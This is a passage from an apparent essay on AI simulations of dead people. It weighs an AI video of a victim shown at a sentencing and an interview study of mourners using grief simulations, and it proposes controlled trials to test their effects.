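Whether the video expressed the family's grief or replaced it depends partly on who worked out what Pelkey would have said. Relatives who leave that to a program lose part of their mourning, as they would with a eulogy. A victim impact statement also lets relatives describe their own loss, and if a likeness speaks in their place, the judge hears less about the people who are still suffering. A court could allow such a video and avoid most of these problems if relatives also spoke in their own names and introduced the video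 as their account of what the victim would have said.

The judge's remark suggests that the video impressed him, but not that it changed the sentence. He might have passed the same sentence after hearing a relative read the words aloud. Researchers could test this by giving many judges the same invented case and varying only whether the statement is written, read by a relative or delivered by a likeness of the victim.

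### Mourners without a comparison group

Li and Lan's twenty-six interviews have a similar limitation. They can't show how often simulations confuse people's memories, or whether the relief that most participants described came from the simulation. Grief often eases with time, so a granddaughter who felt better after six months of these conversations might have felt better anyway. But a single well-described case, that of the woman with the photograph, is enough to show that a user can become unable to tell a simulation's invention from her own past. Interviews can also reveal things that nobody would have thought to ask about in a survey, such as the man's excuse for his forgetful uncle.

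The study excluded people who tried a simulation, found it horrible and stopped after a week, as well as people who used one to say goodbye in a single evening and never needed it again. Li and Lan acknowledge that recruiting online may have attracted people who were open to new technology, which could explain why participants were mostly positive.

A trial could offer simulations to half of a group of willing mourners and ask the others to wait, then compare the two groups' grief after six months and again after a year or two. To measure distortion of memory, researchers would also need a record made beforehand. Each mourner and a brother or sister could separately write down what they remembered of certain days with the dead person. If the mourner remembered a scarf a year later, the researchers could check both accounts for it.
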